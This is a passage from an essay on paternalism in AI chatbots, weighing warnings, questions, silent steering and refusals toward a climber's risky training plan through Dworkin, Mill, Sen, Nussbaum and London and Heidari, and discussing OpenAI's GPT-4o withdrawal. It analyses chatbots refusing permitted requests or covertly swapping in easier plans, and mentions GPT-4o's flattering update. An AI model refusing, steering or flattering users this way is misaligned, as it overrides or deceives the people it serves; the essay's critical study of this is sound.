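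Unlike Odysseus, most people never give this consent, so somebody has to work out what they would agree to if they were rational. Dworkin admits that arguments about this can really be disagreements about values. A developer who thinks no rational person would risk their fingers for a climb could easily conclude that Petra would consent to a refusal.

Soft paternalism lets others intervene when someone isn't acting fully voluntarily but requires them to respect a voluntary choice, whereas hard paternalism sometimes lets them override even a voluntary one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) illustrates the difference with Mill's example of someone about to cross a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him because he speaks another language, a soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and wants to cross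 anyway, a soft paternalist must let him go, but a hard paternalist may still stop him. The philosopher Joel Feinberg defended the soft version.

In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) describes soft paternalism as restricting only choices that were not "substantially" voluntary. Almost no choice is fully voluntary and informed, so a standard that required this would let a soft paternalist interfere nearly as often as a hard one. Petra is excited about the route and hasn't read the medical literature, but she knows that climbers injure their fingers, so her choice seems voluntary enough.

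Correcting people's means also differs from replacing their ends. If Petra wants above all to keep climbing into old age, the plan may defeat her own purpose, and what philosophers call a weak paternalist could interfere. If she would accept damaged fingers to climb this one route, only a strong paternalist could object, because the objection would be to what she values.

Dworkin's discussion of seat belts shows how hard it can be to separate means from ends. He imagines a driver who knows the accident statistics but insists that the inconvenience of fastening a belt outweighs the risk. Dworkin thinks this driver has weighed his values wrongly, because after a serious crash he would admit that the inconvenience hadn't been so bad. By that test, whether Petra weighed her values correctly would depend on whether she got injured and regretted the climb or reached the top and was glad. Dworkin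 doesn't extend his argument to all dangerous activities. A seat belt barely affects driving, whereas a ban on mountain-climbing could take away something central to a person's life.

He adds two limits for laws. The authorities must prove that the harm is serious and likely, and they must use the least restrictive alternative, even if it is expensive or inconvenient. Both limits would also suit a chatbot, for which the less restrictive alternatives are usually easy to carry out.

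### Warnings, questions, silent steering and refusals

The table sets out when four things the chatbot might do for Petra's sake would be paternalistic.

| Behaviour | Petra's position | When it is paternalistic |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a warning | She gets the plan and learns about the risk | If the chatbot repeats the warning to wear her down |
| Asking a question | She can answer it or skip it, and gets the plan | If she gets the plan only by giving an approved answer |
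| Steering silently | She gets an easier plan and thinks it is the one she asked for | Whenever the chatbot does it for her own good |
| Refusing | She knows she has no plan and can look elsewhere | When the reason is her own good, and more seriously if she has nowhere else to go |

A warning is the sort of advice Mill welcomed. Dworkin doesn't count laws that require truthful advertising as paternalistic, because they give consumers information without limiting what they can buy. Asking Petra whether she has trained this hard before is like asking the man at the bridge whether he knows about the damage.

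Silent steering is the hardest behaviour to justify and the one she would be least likely to notice. She can't object to a change she doesn't know about, and she may attempt the route believing she has trained for it. Training on immediate approval wouldn't discourage silent steering, because she would probably rate the disguised plan as highly as the one she asked for.

If a chatbot refuses to help her, she can still ask a coach. When only one chatbot among many refuses, this seems much like a coach declining to take her on. But if every leading chatbot refused because their developers had all used the same list of needs, the refusals would begin to work like a ban.

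Whether a refusal is paternalistic also depends on the reason for it. A chatbot that refused to help because Petra's exhaustion would endanger her climbing partner would be preventing harm to someone else, which isn't paternalistic. Refusing to draft an angry message isn't paternalistic either if the reason is to protect the friend who would receive it.

### Five faults a list can have

Suppose the developer scores replies by their effect on health, weighted 0.5, and autonomy, weighted 0.3. The remaining 0.2 goes to other needs, which the developer assumes the replies won't affect. The last column shows the result if health and autonomy swap weights.

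| Reply | Effect on health | Effect on autonomy | Score | Score with weights swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the plan | −0.4 | +0.6 | −0.02 | +0.18 |
| Dissuade Petra | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.03 | −0.11 |

Petra chose neither set of weights. Writing the plan scores higher whenever autonomy's weight is more than 0.7 times health's, so the developer could reverse the result just by raising autonomy's weight from 0.3 to slightly over 0.35.

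Wrong weights are one of five faults that a fixed list can have. The others are:

- A wrong item. If the developer counted peace of mind as a need, the chatbot would treat Petra's nerves before a hard climb as a harm.
- A missing item. Play is on Nussbaum's list, but this developer left it out. If play deserved the remaining 0.2, and the plan scored +0.5 on it while dissuasion scored −0.3, the totals would become +0.08 and −0.03, and the chatbot should write the plan.
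- One culture's satisfier in place of the need. A developer who measured autonomy by whether people decide alone would mark down a reply that suggested talking to family, although many people willingly make such decisions with their relatives.
- No way to revise it. Petra may have a child next year and start to care more about her safety, but a chatbot with fixed weights would give her the same advice.

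Comparing only two replies also leaves out a better one. Suppose the chatbot wrote the plan with a clear warning and some safer finger exercises, and this halved the harm to her health without reducing her autonomy. This reply would score +0.08 with the original weights and +0.24 with the swapped ones, beating the other two replies under both. The developer's choice of weights does the most damage when the chatbot must either obey people or oppose them, but often it can inform them instead.

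### Whether to have a list at all

Sen and Nussbaum have disagreed about whether to make a list of people's capabilities. Nussbaum defends her list of ten as open-ended, and she words the items abstractly so that each society can work out the details. Because the items are opportunities, the list could support giving Petra access to medical care and honest advice about injuries, but not forcing her to put her health first.

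In a 2004 essay, Sen objected to a single canonical list of capabilities that theorists draw up without public discussion and apply to every society, though he accepted lists made for a particular purpose. He thought that which capabilities matter, and how much, depends on what the list is for, and that discussion can change people's views about both.

Nussbaum replied that appealing to capabilities gives little basis for criticizing a society unless the appeal names the capabilities every society must protect. A community that has always kept girls out of school might leave education off its list, and girls who had adjusted to this might not object. Sen could answer that public reasoning has to include the people losing out and expose their views to information from elsewhere. Many real discussions wouldn't meet that standard.

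A developer can't avoid the question as easily as a philosopher can, because an AI judge needs some standard to apply. A developer who followed Sen could write a provisional list for each use of a chatbot, publish it and let users contest it. One who followed Nussbaum would keep a few items that no local discussion could remove. Neither approach would produce the single score that settled Petra's case, since Nussbaum doesn't allow a surplus of one capability to offset a serious lack of another, and Sen leaves the weights to public discussion.

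### Conditions for overriding someone

London and Heidari use Nussbaum's ten capabilities to describe the minimum to which everyone is entitled, but they let people choose to live below it. For example, someone who could take time off may work punishing hours because they love the job. London and Heidari also set four conditions that must all hold before anyone overrides a competent adult for that person's own good.

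1. The person who interferes knows what the other would choose on reflection, given the other's own values.
2. The other is missing a fact that would change their choice.
3. Nobody can tell them the fact in time for them to choose for themselves.
4. The burdens of interfering don't outweigh the risks of leaving them alone.

They adapt an example from the philosopher Alan Goldman in which two friends are talking on a subway platform. One is so distracted that they step onto a downtown train when they meant to go uptown, and the other pulls them off by the hand. Stopping the whole train would have been disproportionate.

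Overriding Petra would almost never meet the third condition, because a chatbot can tell her about the risk to her fingers instead. Most exceptions are like the case of Odysseus. London and Heidari mention software that people install while sober to stop themselves sending messages while drunk. A user who knows that after quarrels they write things they regret could ask a chatbot to hold their drafts until morning.

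They also suggest that society could reasonably prohibit activities as dangerous as climbing steep mountains without safety gear, if the conditions for justified paternalism hold. But a climber who understands the danger isn't missing a fact, so a ban for the climber's own good would fail the second condition. A ban would need another reason, such as the danger to rescuers.

London and Heidari handle wrong weights well because they don't combine a person's goals into one score. They count one option as better than another only if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. If Petra values both her health and her autonomy, neither writing the plan nor dissuading her counts as better, so the decision stays with her. Adding the warning is better than leaving it out, since it improves her health without reducing her autonomy.

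For simplicity, the model treats people's values as fixed, so it handles revision less well. London and Heidari offer it as a shared vocabulary for people who work on AI and people who work on ethics, not as something for developers to program directly.

### Letting users or the public decide

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want developers to build AI systems that actively help people flourish as well as avoiding harm. The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They warn that such systems could become paternalistic if they contained hidden value judgements, pushed users towards a few approved values and presented this as kindness.

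Their safeguard is to let users and communities decide what a system should aim for. They call it "consented guidance" when users authorise a system to align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals, and "technocratic imposition" when someone else sets those goals for them. Some users may prefer a system that just follows instructions. If Petra tells her chatbot in January that she wants to be climbing at 60, and asks it to remind her of this whenever she proposes something reckless, then a reminder in March is something she asked for.

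This removes most of the developer's power over the weights, but users may not know what is missing from their aims. A lonely user who asks only for help with work may never mention friends. Users' aims can also come from the chatbot. After months of its praise, Ines might sincerely write that she wants encouragement and no criticism. Somebody also still has to choose the default for people who never set aims.

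Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that everyone an AI system affects should negotiate the standards it follows. Each role that AI systems play would have its own standards, much as societies have developed different ones for drivers and doctors. In their account, a good assistant doesn't presume to know what someone values, and it leaves hard choices to them while making sure they are well informed. It may put someone's considered values ahead of an immediate request, and may try to dissuade a person who wants to harm someone out of anger.

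A standard for an assistant that gives exercise advice might require it to ask about past injuries, state the main risks and then provide the plan. Petra would get her plan, and a beginner who didn't know the risks would learn about them. People who rank health and autonomy differently could still accept the standard, because it wouldn't depend on an exact ranking.

Negotiation has its own weaknesses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want standards that could be justified to everyone affected, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject, but they leave open what makes an agreement fair. Companies and insurers might have far more influence over the negotiations than climbers. A general-purpose chatbot also switches roles, so Petra could be talking to a coach, a medical adviser and a friend within three messages.

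| Proposal | Wrong item | Missing item | Wrong weights | Satisfier taken for the need | No way to revise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nussbaum's open-ended list | Debate can remove it | Debate can add it | Mostly avoided, but somebody sets the minimum levels | Abstract wording helps | Can change, probably slowly |
| Sen's public discussion | Debate can remove it | An unpopular need may stay off | The public decides | Local debate helps | Can change at any time |
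| London and Heidari | Possible in the basic minimum | People's own goals fill some gaps | Avoided above the minimum | The model includes each person's society and abilities | Treats values as fixed for now |
| Laukkonen and colleagues | Users can remove it | Users may not know what they lack | Users decide | Users can choose their own satisfiers | Users can change it, but the chatbot may influence them |
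| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | People affected can object | Depends on who takes part | Rules replace weights, but the powerful may shape the rules | Depends on who takes part | People can renegotiate |

User-written aims and negotiated standards fail in different cases, so a developer could combine them. Negotiated standards would set a minimum, such as always disclosing a serious risk of injury, and users' aims would guide everything beyond that minimum.

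### Whether approval is any more neutral

A supporter of training on needs can reply that training on approval also imposes the developer's choices, because the developer decides whose approval to collect, what to ask and when. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on how people's stated preferences about an experience can vary with when researchers ask. Suppose a chatbot writes the plan for 100 climbers and dissuades another 100, and both groups rate its advice twice.

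| Reply | Approve that evening | Approve at the end of the season |
|---|---|---|
| Write the plan | 90 | 55 |
| Dissuade the climber | 40 | 60 |

A developer who collects the climbers' ratings that evening trains the chatbot to write risky plans, while one who waits until the end of the season trains it to talk climbers out of them. The developer chooses the date, not the climbers, so the developer can't avoid responsibility for the result by saying that the users decided.

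Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler make a similar point about what they call nudges. Whoever arranges a school cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, which influences what children eat, so Sunstein and Thaler think it might as well be the healthy food. A chatbot likewise has to put something first in its answer. But some kinds of influence respect people more than others, even if no arrangement is neutral. Whichever date the developer picks, the ratings still reflect the climbers' own standards, while a fixed weight of 0.5 on health reflects the developer's. The reply therefore shows that approval isn't neutral, but not that training on it is as paternalistic as training on a fixed list.

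The developer's motive may also have nothing to do with the climbers' good. Immediate ratings are cheap to collect, and a chatbot that gets high ones may keep its customers. London and Heidari distinguish paternalism, which aims at the good of the person being influenced, from exploitation, which aims at someone else's material gain. A developer who trains a chatbot to flatter people because flattery sells is not being paternalistic, but this does little to justify the training.

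### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI set its own judgement against the wishes of some of its users when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, at the launch of GPT-5. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the model back. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), the model returned only for paying subscribers, some of whom had become attached to it. GPT-4o had a reputation for pleasing people, and OpenAI had already had to withdraw an especially flattering update to it in April 2025.

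On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said the users who had objected in August wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. OpenAI said it had since improved the personality of its newer models and let users adjust their warmth and enthusiasm. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring old models let it focus on those most people use. It acknowledged that some users would find the loss frustrating.

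None of these reasons concerns the users' own good, so the withdrawal, as OpenAI explained it, wasn't paternalistic. In the same announcement, OpenAI promised fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses" and endorsed "treating adults like adults". If OpenAI had withdrawn the model because it thought users' attachment was bad for them, Dworkin's limits would have applied. The company would have needed strong evidence of harm and would have had to try something less restrictive first, such as telling users about the risk.

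The 0.1% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If only paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o, and one user in 20 paid, then 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Even 0.1% would be 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users.

The figure also doesn't show how much those users lost. For someone who used GPT-4o to brainstorm, a newer model may have been as good or better. For someone who relied on it for company, the model was a satisfier, and whether their need went unmet depends on whether they could find company elsewhere. OpenAI offered warmer settings as a replacement, but GPT-5.1, one of the models it had improved, left ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.
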